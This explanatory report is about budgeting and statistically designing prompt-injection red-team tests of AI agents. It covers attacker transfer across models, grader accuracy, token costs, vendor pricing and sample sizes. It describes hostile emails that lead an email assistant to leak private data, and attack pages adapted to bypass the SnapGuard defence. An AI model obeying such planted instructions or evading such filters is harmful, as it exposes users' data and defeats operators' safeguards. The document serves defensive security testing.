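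Two 2026 papers with three authors in common seem to disagree about whether trained attackers work on new models. In August, *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) said that they "often generalize poorly to new target LLMs". In September, Yin and colleagues reported that their attacker worked on six models it had never trained against. Within ten tries, it succeeded in 95.4% of cases against DeepSeek-v4-flash, the easiest of the six, but in only 21.8% against Gemini-3.6-flash, the hardest. Before training, it had almost never succeeded against any of the six.

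The difference probably comes from how the attackers were trained. The August paper bases its warning on earlier work rather than its own test, and the warning concerns attackers that learned mainly from one target. The September attacker trained against GPT-5-nano, GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra in turn, each harder to attack than the last. Results from partway through its training support the August warning. After training on GPT-5-nano alone, the attacker failed in all 1,800 attempts against GPT-5.6-Terra. The attacks from Qwen were similarly useless against Opus 4.5.

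Even the fully trained attacker had trouble with a target tougher than any it had practised on. It succeeded in only 7.3% of cases within ten tries against GPT-5.6-Sol, the most robust model in the GPT-5.6 family. A low score from a reused attacker can therefore mean either that the target is secure or that the attacker is not good enough.

Wang and colleagues propose sharing written strategies instead. Their system keeps notes on what has worked, selects the most relevant ones for each new case and refines its attack over up to ten tries. In a test of just 21 scenarios from the Gray Swan competition, it succeeded in 76.2% of them against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 61.9% against GPT-5.1, although its notes came from attacks on other models. Against Opus 4.5 it succeeded only once (4.8%). Shared strategies seem to carry over well, but they are also less effective against the most robust models.

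Further training against a model can make a reused attacker much more effective, and the benefit can carry over to the model's next version. Yin and colleagues' attacker succeeded in 35.5% of cases against Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2 before further training against that model, and in 82.3% afterwards. Without any more training, it succeeded in 73.9% of cases against the next version, Muse-Spark-1.3, compared with 22.0% for the attacker that had not received the extra training. An organisation that keeps using models from one developer may therefore benefit from such training in more than one test.

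### What to share and what to repeat

The invented company can build most of its testing material once, but reusing it on each new configuration still takes some work.

| Item | Can configurations share it? | Work for each configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | yes, if the tools and data are similar | adapt the task and the place where hostile text appears |
| Test software | yes | connect the target and check that it does its normal job |
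| Attack library | yes | replay it, then add any new attacks that work |
| Trained attacker | yes, as a starting point | run it, and consider more training if it rarely succeeds |
| Grader | yes | compare its decisions with human judgement |
| A pass | no | test the configuration itself |

A pass differs from the other items because testers learn less from a failed attack than from a successful one. If a stored attack makes the email assistant send private data to a stranger, testers only have to confirm that the grader was right to know that the configuration has a weakness, even if it resists every other attack. If the stored attack fails, they know only that it did not work that time.

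Suppose the company's testers find 60 attacks that work on the small model in the email assistant. They replay them all on the large model and none succeeds. This would be weak grounds for recording a pass, because the competition suggests that it could easily happen even if the large model had serious weaknesses. None of the Qwen attacks worked on Opus 4.5, but participants broke Opus in 13 scenarios.

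Suppose the company starts with the large model and finds only ten attacks, seven of which also work on the small model. It has learned about seven weaknesses in the small model without a fresh search, and can begin fixing them at once. It still doesn't know how many others the small model has, so replaying the attacks saved search effort but didn't show that either model passes the test.

Failed attacks can greatly overstate how secure a model is. An attacker trained only on GPT-5-nano made 1,800 attempts against GPT-5.6-Terra, across 180 test cases, and none succeeded. After the attacker had also trained on GPT-5.6-Luna and then on Terra itself, it succeeded in 58.3% of the same cases within ten tries, although Terra had not changed. Yin and colleagues note that no successes in 1,800 attempts does not prove a success rate of exactly zero.

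The same caution applies to safeguards. Zhang and colleagues tested SnapGuard, a defence that checks screenshots for signs of attack, on a web-browsing agent. Standard hostile pages succeeded 15.9% of the time, but pages adapted to get past SnapGuard succeeded 80.6% of the time. If the company adds a stricter filter and replays its old library, a lower success rate may mean only that the filter detects old attacks.

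A configuration can also have a low attack success rate because the agent is bad at ordinary tasks. In TRAP, Llama 4 Maverick had the second-lowest attack success rate, at 17%, but it completed only 22% of the ordinary tasks without an attack. An agent that gets lost on a website may never reach the hostile text, or may fail to act on it. Testers should therefore run some ordinary tasks on each configuration first. If it fails many of them, a low attack success rate is not good evidence that it is secure, and an upgrade that makes the agent more competent could also make it easier to exploit.

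### Rechecking the grader on each new model

Graders can be shared, but their accuracy may change when the model changes. The program that grades the email assistant from its records does not depend on how the model phrases its replies, so it should keep working with a new model as long as the tools and records stay the same. A grader that interprets the model's answer is more likely to lose accuracy with a new model.

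*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the judgements of AI models used as graders with those of humans. Graders that had done well on one model's answers became less reliable on answers from other models, or from models with different defences, because the wording of the answers changed. The type of attack also affected reliability, and its effect depended on which model was answering. An organisation testing a new model with a new attack therefore can't calculate a separate correction for each and apply both.

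While searching for attacks, Hofer and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to judge from an agent's first response whether an attack was working. They then compared its verdicts with those of a program that checked what the agent had actually done. GPT-5-mini missed no real successes, but it counted many failed attacks as successful.

| Target model | Share of all verdicts that were correct | Share of reported successes that were real |
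|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 53.1% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 29.4% |

The grader looks much more reliable on GPT-5 in the first column because most attacks on GPT-5 fail, and the grader got credit for recognising those failures. When it reported a success on GPT-5, it was wrong about 70% of the time. If the company used this grader without checking it, the measured attack success rate for GPT-5 would be more than three times the true value.

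A grader can also miss real successes, which is more dangerous because nobody investigates them. For each new model, people should review a sample of both the reported successes and the reported failures. When successful attacks are rare, they can usually review all the reported successes. A random sample of the reported failures may contain no missed successes, so it helps to add some cases where the grader's confidence was low and some where an attack is already known to have worked.

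## Pricing the test of one configuration

Even with shared test material, someone has to connect each configuration, run the attacks, check the grader and write up the findings. A planner can price that work by multiplying the token cost of one attempt by the number of attempts, then adding the cost of staff time.

### What one attempt costs

Model providers charge by the token, a unit of text somewhat shorter than a word, and output tokens cost more than input tokens. An agent calls the model several times during one task and usually resends the whole conversation each time, so the customer pays for the same instructions and tool descriptions on every call.

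Suppose the email assistant starts with 6,000 tokens and makes five calls. Between calls, the conversation grows by 2,000 tokens, which are the model's last reply and the mail it has just opened. The five inputs are 6,000, 8,000, 10,000, 12,000 and 14,000 tokens, or 50,000 in total. For m calls, a starting length of a and growth of b per step, the general formula is

**input tokens = m × a + b × m × (m − 1) / 2**

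If each call also produces 500 output tokens, the attempt produces 2,500. The table shows the attempt's price at the September 2025 rates recorded in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025).

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | One attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $0.10 | $0.40 | 0.6 cents |
| GPT-5 | $1.25 | $10 | 8.75 cents |
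| Claude Opus 4.1 | $15 | $75 | 93.75 cents |

These rates are more than a year old and only illustrate the method. A planner should replace them with current rates from the provider's price page. The price depends heavily on the model, since the same attempt costs about 150 times as much on Opus 4.1 as on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Caching can lower these figures, because providers may charge less for text that repeats an earlier call. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, use this formula for the cost of a call:

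**C = (I − R − W) × p_I + R × p_R + W × p_W + O × p_O**

I is the number of input tokens, including R tokens read from the cache and W tokens written to it. O is the number of output tokens, and each p is the matching price per token. In the email example, 36,000 of the 50,000 input tokens repeat earlier text. If reading from the cache costs a tenth of the normal input price and writing to it costs the normal price, the cost of the GPT-5 attempt falls from 8.75 cents to 4.7 cents.

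Reasoning raises the cost because providers bill reasoning tokens as output tokens. If the high setting adds 2,000 tokens of reasoning to each call, the same attempt costs 14.7 cents, about three times as much. Two configurations that differ only in their reasoning setting may be almost equally secure, but one can cost much more to test.

The attacker and the grader may also need model calls. At GPT-5 rates, an attacker model that reads 5,000 tokens and writes 1,000 adds 1.6 cents per attempt. Three model graders that each read 10,000 tokens and write 300 add another 4.7 cents, as much as the target costs. The email assistant needs no model grader because a program can check its records, and a replay needs no attacker model.

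### From one attempt to a whole test

Pricing staff time requires an hourly rate. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, assumed $150 an hour for expert work when it compared the costs of people and AI agents, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The task was to speed up the training of a small language model, so the rate is only a rough guide to what a security tester costs.

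The next table uses it to price two tests of the email assistant. The reduced test replays 100 stored attacks five times each, and the full test adds 1,000 attempts with new attacks. The hours and the numbers of attempts are invented. Model calls cost the same as in the GPT-5 example with caching.

| Part | Reduced test | Full test |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting the target and running ordinary tasks | 2 hours, $300 | 2 hours, $300 |
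| Attacks by hand | none | 8 hours, $1,200 |
| Attacker-model calls | none | $16 |
| Target calls | 500 attempts, $24 | 1,500 attempts, $71 |
| Grading by program | about $0 | about $0 |
| Human review of findings | 1 hour, $150 | 4 hours, $600 |
| Report | 1 hour, $150 | 2 hours, $300 |
| Total | $624 | $2,487 |

Staff time makes up more than 96% of the cost of the full test. Even at Opus 4.1 rates, about 45 cents per attempt with caching, the total rises only to about $3,090. For a short task like this one, the company would save more by shortening the report than by finding a cheaper model.

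Human review takes longer when more attacks succeed. At a 5% success rate, 1,500 attempts would produce 75 successful attacks, and four hours is enough to spend three minutes on each. At a 20% success rate there would be 300, which would take 15 hours to review and add $1,650 to the price. A weak configuration can therefore cost more to test than a strong one. Grouping near-identical attacks and reviewing a few from each group would limit the increase.

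The table leaves out the cost of building the test environment because the company pays it once per environment. Kapoor and colleagues found that setting up a single benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems, could take a person-week before they built shared software to do it. At $150 an hour, a 40-hour week costs $6,000. That comes to $600 for each of the email assistant's ten configurations and $1,200 for each of the document search's five. These shares fall if the company reuses the environment in later rounds.

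A retest after a fix also needs its own price. Replaying the library costs $624. The testers should also look for ways around the fix, and two hours of that work brings the total to $924. The yearly formula already counts a retest as another round, so the price of the first test should not include it.

### What leaderboards show about longer tasks

A coding agent may make dozens of model calls for one task, and the model costs of testing it can exceed the staff costs. The best public evidence on these costs comes from leaderboards for agent capability tests. These tests involve no attacker, but they are a useful price guide because a security attempt also requires an agent to work through a task.

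Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, in which nine models attempted tasks from nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. That averages about $1.84 per run, or about $494 for each of the 81 model-benchmark pairs.

The $494 overstates the price of running one agent on one benchmark once, because many agent-benchmark pairs were run more than once, with different scaffolds or reasoning settings. The most expensive benchmark averaged just over $450 per evaluation, and the cheapest averaged $13. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, cites another tally of $46,000 for 242 evaluations, or about $190 each.

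The count of about 2.5 billion tokens for the runs in the original study, or 115,000 per run, is probably too low. It implies an average price of $16 per million tokens, which is more than the input price of Opus 4.1, the most expensive of the nine models. Kapoor and colleagues also write that agents often use hundreds of thousands of tokens in a run.

Costs within a single benchmark can also differ widely from the average. According to Hugging Face, running an agent once through the 50 coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified Mini costs between $4 and $1,600, or between 8 cents and $32 per task, depending on the agent. Kapoor and colleagues did not test Opus 4.1 on one web-browsing benchmark because they estimated that it would cost about $20,000.

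Srinivasan and Menzies recalculated the cost of 34 passes through 48 of the coding tasks as $5,399.89, an average of $3.31 per attempt. If attacks on the invented company's coding agent cost as much, the 1,500 attempts in a full test would cost about $4,960 in target calls. With the same staff hours as for the email assistant, the whole test would cost about $7,400, three times as much as the email test.

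Security testers can often reduce this cost by starting each scenario partway through the task, as the Gray Swan competition did, to avoid paying for the earlier steps again. They can also stop an attempt once the agent has taken the harmful action, unless they need the final reply to see whether the agent hid the attack from the user.

### The effect of the scaffold

Two agents that use the same model can cost very different amounts to test, because their scaffolds can differ in how often they call the model and how much text they send it. Hugging Face reports that the Exgentic project spent $22,000 comparing agent configurations and found a 33-fold spread in cost on identical tasks. Hugging Face attributes the spread to the choice of scaffold.

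In a web browsing example, also from Kapoor and colleagues, an agent that combined the SeeAct scaffold with GPT-5 cost $171, while one that combined Browser-Use with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577. Their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. The nine-fold difference in cost can't be attributed to the scaffold alone, because the agents also used different models.

The 33-fold difference is the largest in one comparison, and most scaffold changes will affect cost less. Still, an increase of that size would raise the cost of the target calls in the full email test from $71 to about $2,330 and almost double the price of the test. A planner should therefore measure the cost again after a major change to the scaffold, even if the model and its token price stay the same.

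### Checking the estimate with a pilot

Published costs can be badly wrong. When Srinivasan and Menzies recalculated 333 leaderboard costs from token records, the typical published figure matched theirs, but about one in twenty was at least five times their figure. In the worst case, the leaderboard listed $489.29 for an evaluation that they priced at $41.76. Based on the records, the software had apparently counted cached tokens twice. Other gaps came from old price lists. For example, 16 evaluations of OpenAI's o3 were priced at five times the later rate.

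A small pilot on the company's own system is a better basis for a budget, as long as it includes a fair share of expensive tasks. In the coding benchmark, tasks that most agents failed cost $4.38 per attempt, compared with $2.59 for medium-difficulty tasks. An estimate based on the medium tasks alone was about 20% too low. For a security test, the pilot should use a random sample of scenarios, including long ones.

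The planner should then multiply the mean cost per attempt by the number of attempts. Using the median would underestimate the total if a few very long attempts account for much of the bill. If nine attempts in a pilot cost 5 cents each and the tenth costs $2, the median is 5 cents but the mean is 24.5 cents, so 1,500 attempts should cost about $368 rather than $75.

A spending limit also helps, but it cannot be exact because nobody knows what an attempt will cost until it finishes. In one set of simulations with a budget of about $540, Srinivasan and Menzies found that a method that bought one task at a time always overspent, but by only $3.04 on average. Methods that committed to a whole evaluation at once overspent by more. Testing software should therefore check the running total after every attempt.

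### Attack sets and grading

Attack sets for models without tools can be very cheap. *AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) reports a total of $115.85 in model charges for building two sets with Microsoft's automated system. Testing each further model then cost $1 to $3. A company with three models would pay less than $125 in model charges.

Those prices cover only model calls, not the time of the people who built and supervised the system. The tests also involved chat models that had no mailbox or other tools. The $1 to $3 is the price of a replay, so it applies to the reduced test. A fresh search against each new model will cost more.

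Grading took 54% to 72% of the spending because three models judged every attempt and had to read both the attack and the answer. A company might save money by letting one cheap model grade everything and sending only doubtful cases to the other two. It would first have to check how many successful attacks the cheap grader misses.

The choice of grader can affect the cost of a test as much as the number of graders. Hugging Face gives prices for PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce research papers. A run on one paper costs about $400 in model calls. Grading that run costs $66 with OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, but about $830 with the larger o1, which is about twice the cost of the run itself.

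### Ways of buying a test

An organisation can use its own staff, hire a consultancy, pay per run, buy a subscription or hold a prize competition. The prices are hard to compare because they cover different parts of the work.

| Way of buying | What the buyer pays for | What can lead to another charge |
|---|---|---|
| Own staff | salaries, even in months with nothing to test | model calls, or extra staff in busy months |
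| Consultancy | an agreed piece of work on an agreed target | another model or environment, or a late retest |
| Per run or request | each attempt or call that the seller's software makes | repeats, new versions and retests |
| Subscription | access for a period, up to a stated limit | extra targets, users or attempts |
| Prize competition | prizes, a hosted copy of the system and model calls | a new competition after a major change |

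A large customer may be able to negotiate a price below the list price on a seller's website. The unit of charge often matters more than the quoted price. Suppose a consultancy quotes $20,000 per target. If the whole email assistant counts as one target under the contract, the company pays $20,000. If each model counts as a separate target, it pays $60,000, and if each of the ten configurations does, it pays $200,000. The contract should therefore list the configurations by name.

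The agreement should also specify what happens when a model changes. If a provider redirects a model name to a different model, the seller could treat that model as a new target even though the company changed nothing. Retests can cause a similar dispute. If the price includes one retest within 30 days and the engineers need six weeks to fix the problem, the company will have to pay separately for the retest.

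Charges per run suit an organisation that tests rarely, but the word "run" needs a definition. One attempt on the email assistant takes five model calls, so paying 10 cents per request could cost five times as much as paying 10 cents per attempt. Replaying 100 attacks five times on all 26 configurations takes 13,000 attempts, which would cost $1,300 if billed per attempt and $6,500 if billed per request. The buyer should ask whether failed connections and ordinary test tasks are billed too. If the seller attacks the buyer's own system, the model calls that system makes will also appear on the buyer's model bill.

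A subscription pays for itself only if the company tests often enough. If it costs $24,000 a year and saves two staff hours, worth $300, on each reduced test, the company breaks even after 80 tests a year. Four rounds over 26 configurations would be enough, at 104 tests, but four rounds over ten configurations would be only 40. If the subscription covers only five targets, the company should first check the price of the others.

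Using its own staff gives the company the most control over timing and keeps knowledge of the system in-house. At 16 hours per full test, one person testing full-time for 1,600 hours a year could run 100 tests. A company that needs only ten may be better off hiring outside testers or training an engineer who already has other work. Even a company with enough staff may want an occasional outside test, because its own testers can get used to looking in the same places.

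Prize competitions bring in many more people, but the prizes are only part of the cost. At 4.7 cents per attempt, as in the email example, the roughly 272,000 attempts in the Gray Swan competition would have cost about $12,800 in target calls, on top of the $40,000 in prizes. At the leaderboard average of $1.84, the calls would have cost about $500,000. Organisers must also host a realistic copy of the system, check claims and handle disputes. A competition makes most sense when several organisations share the cost, or when one set of attacks will be useful for many models.

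However it buys the test, the organisation should ask for the attacks, the full record of each attempt and the grader's decisions. Hugging Face argues that laboratories, universities and auditors keep paying for overlapping evaluations because most publish only a final score. Similarly, a company that receives only a report cannot replay the attacks after a fix or use them on its next model, so it has to pay someone to find them again.

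### Why falling token prices may not lower the bill

Token prices have generally fallen, sometimes sharply. According to Srinivasan and Menzies, the price of OpenAI's o3 fell 80%, from $10 to $2 per million input tokens and from $40 to $8 per million output tokens.

A company benefits fully from such a cut if it keeps using the same model for the same tasks. But security testers have to attack the models the company uses. If the company always moves to the best new model, a lower price for last year's model is little help in predicting this year's bill.

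Newer models also handle longer tasks, and the cost of an attempt can grow faster than the number of calls. If the email assistant makes 20 calls instead of five, its input grows tenfold, from 50,000 to 500,000 tokens. At the GPT-5 rates, with caching, the price of an attempt rises from 4.7 cents to 21.2 cents. Token prices would have to fall by almost 80% to keep the cost of an attempt the same. The price of o3 fell by about that much, but a planner cannot count on a similar cut before the next round.

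In capability testing, longer tasks can offset lower prices. In 2022, running one model through HELM, a set of 42 mostly short text scenarios, cost between $85 and $10,926 in model charges. One complete evaluation on the newer PaperBench costs about $9,500 because each agent works for hours on each of 20 papers.

Attacks can also cost more to find in more robust models. Gautam and colleagues spent $41.07 to find 579 successful attacks on four moderately robust models, or about 7 cents each. Against two more robust models, they spent $74.78 and found 258, or about 29 cents each. These amounts are tiny, and a company can reuse the attacks, but the fourfold difference suggests that testers with a fixed search budget will find fewer attacks as models become more robust.

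To see why its bill has changed, a company can record the tokens used in each round and price them twice, once at current rates and once at the first round's rates. *AstaBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI research agents, uses a frozen price list to keep costs comparable over time. Suppose token prices halve while the email assistant goes from five calls to 20. An attempt would then cost 10.6 cents, more than twice as much as before. At the old prices it would have cost 21.2 cents, so the extra calls raised the cost by more than the price cut lowered it.

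## Deciding how many attacks and repeats to run

The invented company makes 500 attempts in its reduced test and 1,500 in its full test, but nothing yet justifies either number. The right number depends on what the company wants to claim. Showing that an attack can work takes far fewer attempts than showing that attacks rarely work, and detecting a small change between two versions can take thousands.

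### Why one run per attack is weak evidence

Because a model's output varies, an attack that fails on one run may succeed on the next. CAISI tested attacks that tried to make a model perform five harmful tasks, such as running a malicious script or sending a stranger the user's files. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt per attack and 80% with 25. The 80% figure is more relevant if an attacker can send 25 emails for free.

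If every attack had a 57% chance of succeeding on each run, almost all of them would have succeeded at least once in 25 runs, and the success rate would have risen more than it did. Some attacks must therefore have failed on nearly every run, so a tester needs to try different attacks as well as repeat each one.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, while varying the random seed and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got different verdicts on different runs. For one model, a single run agreed with the majority of the 20 runs 92.5% of the time. Agreement rose to 95% with three runs and 98% with ten. These were plain requests to small chat models, so the percentages may not hold for a large model inside an agent. A majority verdict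 is too lenient for security tests, because an attacker needs only one success.

Setting the temperature to zero does not remove all variation. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) found that 1.0% to 4.3% of verdicts still changed between runs, because the other requests a server is handling can slightly alter its arithmetic. Testers should use the production temperature. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores, since the model may then behave differently.

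Repeats also give the grader more chances to make a mistake. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a model answered 50 harmful requests 100 times each. The share of requests with at least one reported success was 100%, 80% or 50%, depending on the grading method. The method that gave 100% counted any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success, and some of those answers were incoherent. If a grader wrongly reports success on 1% of failed attempts, an attack that never works has a 63% chance of being reported as successful at least once in 100 repeats.

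### More attacks or more repeats

A test can grow by adding different attacks (n) or more repeats of each one (k). Miller shows how each affects the uncertainty of the average success rate:

**variance = (V + W / k) / n**

V measures how much the attacks differ in their underlying success rates, and W measures the random variation between runs of the same attack. More repeats shrink only the second term, while more attacks shrink both. In Miller's example, the underlying rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, so V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. The table applies those values to three ways of allocating 500 attempts. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true average.

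| Plan | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 500 attacks, once each | 2.2 percentage points |
| 100 attacks, 5 times each | 3.4 percentage points |
| 20 attacks, 25 times each | 6.7 percentage points |

Running 500 different attacks once each would give the best estimate of an average. But the company has only 100 stored attacks, and writing 400 more would take staff time, while repeats require only model calls. Running each stored attack five times is a reasonable compromise.

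Repeats are also the only way to learn whether a particular attack still works. An attack that works half the time has only a 3% chance of failing five times in a row. One that works 10% of the time has a 59% chance, and testers would need 29 repeats for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. It makes sense to save the extra repeats for attacks that would do serious damage, such as stealing files.

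Too few repeats can also hide differences between models. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) compared four models that looked similar with three or fewer samples per prompt but had substantially different failure rates with 20 to 100.

### How many attempts it takes to see a success

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that N attempts all fail is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% and solving for N gives the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success:

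**N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)**

Gemini 2.5 Pro had an attack success rate of 8.5% in the Gray Swan competition, so a company would need 34 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Claude Opus 4.5 had a rate of 0.5%, so it would need 598. The safer model costs more to test because it needs almost 18 times as many attempts. With 34 attempts, the company would have only a 16% chance of seeing a success on it.

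The competition results give some support for treating the success rate as constant. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts for every model. For several models, though, successes began to rise faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found a good strategy and started reusing it. A test that stops earlier may miss this increase.

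The success rate also depends on whether you count every attempt or only those submitted for judging. Participants saw the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit an attack, and they submitted about a quarter of their attempts. The overall success rate was 3.2% per attempt but 12.8% per submission. A planner who uses 12.8% in the formula and then counts every attempt will stop much too early.

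### What a clean result shows

The same formula applies when no attack succeeds. If the true success rate were 1%, 299 independent attempts would all fail slightly less than 5% of the time. So after 299 failures, the company can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. When every attempt fails, the 95% upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of attempts, so 500 failures give a limit of about 0.6%.

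Lower limits require many more attempts. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a 0.1% limit takes 2,995 clean attempts. With 520 attempts, the size of one widely used set of harmful prompts, a model with a true rate of 0.1% would still pass every attempt 59% of the time.

A plan that allows one successful attack needs 473 attempts to support the 1% claim. An imperfect grader also raises the number of attempts needed. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) treats the measured failure rate as a mixture of false alarms and real failures that the grader catches. If a grader catches only 70% of successful attacks, a true rate of 1% is measured as 0.7%, even with no false alarms. Ruling out a true rate of 1% then takes 427 attempts with no recorded successes, instead of 299.

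Testing many configurations creates another problem. Suppose the company selects 12 of its 26 configurations and approves each one that survives 299 attempts. If all 12 really had a rate of 1%, there would be a 46% chance that at least one passed by luck. To keep that chance below 5%, the company can divide the 5% by 12:

**N = ln(0.05 / 12) / ln(0.99) ≈ 546**

The 12 tests then take 6,552 attempts in total instead of 3,588, or 546 per configuration instead of 299. The number per configuration grows slowly as more are tested, reaching 623 if the company tests all 26. Running 299 attempts on each is enough if the company will approve the group only when all 12 pass, because a weak configuration would then have to pass its own test for the group to be approved, and the chance of that is already below 5%.

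### Comparing two versions

When a provider releases a new version, the company may want to know whether it is easier to attack than the old one. If the success rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of attempts on each version is

**N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²**

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists (80% power). Telling 1% from 2% takes about 2,300 attempts on each version. Telling 8.5% from 17% takes only about 240, although the rate doubles in both cases. With a reduced test's 500 attempts, the company could reliably detect a rise from 1% only if the new rate were at least about 3.7%.

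Running the same attacks on both versions can reduce the number of attacks needed, because some attacks are harder than others on both versions and those differences cancel out. The bracket in the formula shrinks by twice the covariance, which measures how much the two sets of results vary together. With a correlation of 0.5, the company needs about 1,200 attacks instead of 2,300. In the best case, every attack that beats the old version also beats the new one, and about 780 are enough. The company can estimate the correlation from its earlier rounds. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, can simulate the power of a test with linked items. It also corrects for multiple comparisons across every pair of models, so a user cannot report only the pairs that look significant.

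Testers should rerun the attacks on the old version instead of relying on its stored results. An attack enters the library because it once worked, perhaps by luck, so it will tend to do worse the next time even if nothing has changed. Testers can also compare two samples from the same model, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does. If they find a difference, something is wrong with the test.

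### What the attempts cost

The sample costs in the table are based on 4.7 cents per attempt for the email assistant and $3.31 per attempt for the coding agent, and they include only target calls. The last two rows give the cost for one version, so comparing two versions costs twice as much.

| Aim | Attempts | Email assistant | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| See a success if the rate is 8.5% | 34 | $2 | $113 |
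| See a success if the rate is 0.5% | 598 | $28 | $1,979 |
| Show a rate below 1% | 299 | $14 | $990 |
| Show it for each of 12 configurations | 546 | $26 | $1,807 |
| Tell 1% from 2%, separate attacks | 2,315 | $109 | $7,663 |
| Tell 1% from 2%, same attacks, correlation 0.5 | 1,222 | $57 | $4,045 |

Even the largest sample for the email assistant costs less than an hour of staff time, so the company has little reason to run fewer attempts. Comparing two versions of the coding agent with separate attacks costs over $15,000.

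Repeats multiply costs in capability testing too. Hugging Face estimates that running every task eight times would raise the cost of Kapoor and colleagues' agent evaluation from $40,000 to about $320,000. In Miller's example, eight repeats cut the variance by 58%, while eight times as many tasks would cut it by 87.5%. If new tasks are available, they are a better use of the extra $280,000.

### When attempts are related

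All these sample sizes depend on the attempts being independent, which they rarely are. Attempts in one scenario share the same tools, task and hostile email, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Kaur uses a standard correction:

**effective attempts = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)**

Here m is the number of attempts in each group, and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Suppose the company makes 300 attempts, 25 in each of 12 scenarios, and ρ is 0.1. The 300 attempts give about as much information as 88 independent ones, so a clean result puts the rate below about 3.3% instead of 1%. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 1,017 attempts at 25 per scenario. Kaur describes the correction as an approximation, so it is better for planning than for the final analysis, which should model the groups directly.

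The effect can be larger in practice. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one, so the questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. In the Gray Swan competition, four of the five largest groups of near-identical successful attacks each came entirely from one person, so dozens of successes may reflect a single discovery. Adding scenarios usually helps more than adding attempts to existing ones.

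### Attackers who adapt

A person attacking the email assistant adapts each attack to the previous reply. Kaur argues that such a campaign counts as one trial, however many messages it contains. A second independent trial requires a different tester who starts again knowing nothing about the first attempt. The eight hours of manual attacks in the company's full test are therefore one trial, or two if two people work separately.

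One trial can still be strong evidence if the testers are good. In Kaur's invented example, a campaign would break 90% of insecure models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is insecure fall by a factor of nine. When harm is rare, it might take thousands of fixed prompts to provide equally strong evidence. A campaign that would break 90% of insecure models and 85% of acceptable ones is much less informative. To estimate how often its testers would break an insecure model, the company can keep a configuration with a known weakness and check how often they find it.

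An upper limit on the success rate applies only to the kind of attack sampled, however large the sample. Yin and colleagues' early attacker made 1,800 failed attempts against GPT-5.6-Terra. If these had been independent, they would have put the success rate below 0.17%, but the same attacker did far better against Terra after more training. CAISI makes the same point about real adversaries, who keep looking for new attacks and tailor them to their targets.

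Testers who adapt their attacks also need separate cases to measure the result, because an attack tuned on 20 emails will look better on those 20 than on others. CAISI developed its own attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet using a random subset of the tasks, then measured their success on the remaining tasks.

### Stopping rules

Extending a test after a disappointing result gives a bad configuration another chance to pass. Suppose testers plan 299 attempts with no successes allowed, see one success, and carry on to 473 in the hope of seeing no more. A plan that allowed one success from the start would need exactly 473 attempts. Either plan alone would pass a configuration with a true attack success rate of 1% about 5% of the time. Accepting either outcome raises that to 7.6%, and further extensions raise it more. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid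 guarantees*, point out that someone who keeps checking an ordinary significance test will eventually get a false positive.

The simplest remedy is to write down the stopping rule before the first attempt. For the email assistant, the rule might be to stop and fix the weakness after the first confirmed success, and to pass the configuration if 546 attempts all fail. Under this rule, testing a configuration with an 8.5% attack success rate takes about 12 attempts on average, and testing one with a 0.5% rate takes about 187. However, the rule gives a poor estimate of the success rate. If the first success comes on the fourth attempt, the true rate could be far from 25%.

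Some statistical methods let testers check the results as often as they like and stop or continue at any point, but they require more attempts. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains them as a bet against a hypothesis, in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. Suppose the hypothesis is that attacks succeed at least 1% of the time. The tester starts with an imaginary $1, gains about 0.8% after each failed attack and loses 80% after each success. If the hypothesis is true, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. Reaching $20 takes 373 attempts if no attack succeeds, compared with 299 for a test whose size is fixed in advance, and each success adds about 200 more.

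Zhou and colleagues apply this idea to audits in which the tester also chooses what to try next. In some of their experiments, 20 observations were enough to reach a conclusion. They warn that passing such an audit shows that a system is robust only if the tester's strategy would eventually find any weakness.

Another rule is to stop when the estimate is precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing once the plausible range for a success rate is narrower than a preset width. With a width of five percentage points, the software skipped 57% to 97% of the planned trials in nine evaluations, each with 200 items and ten repeats per item. The scores changed by 0.6 percentage points on average.

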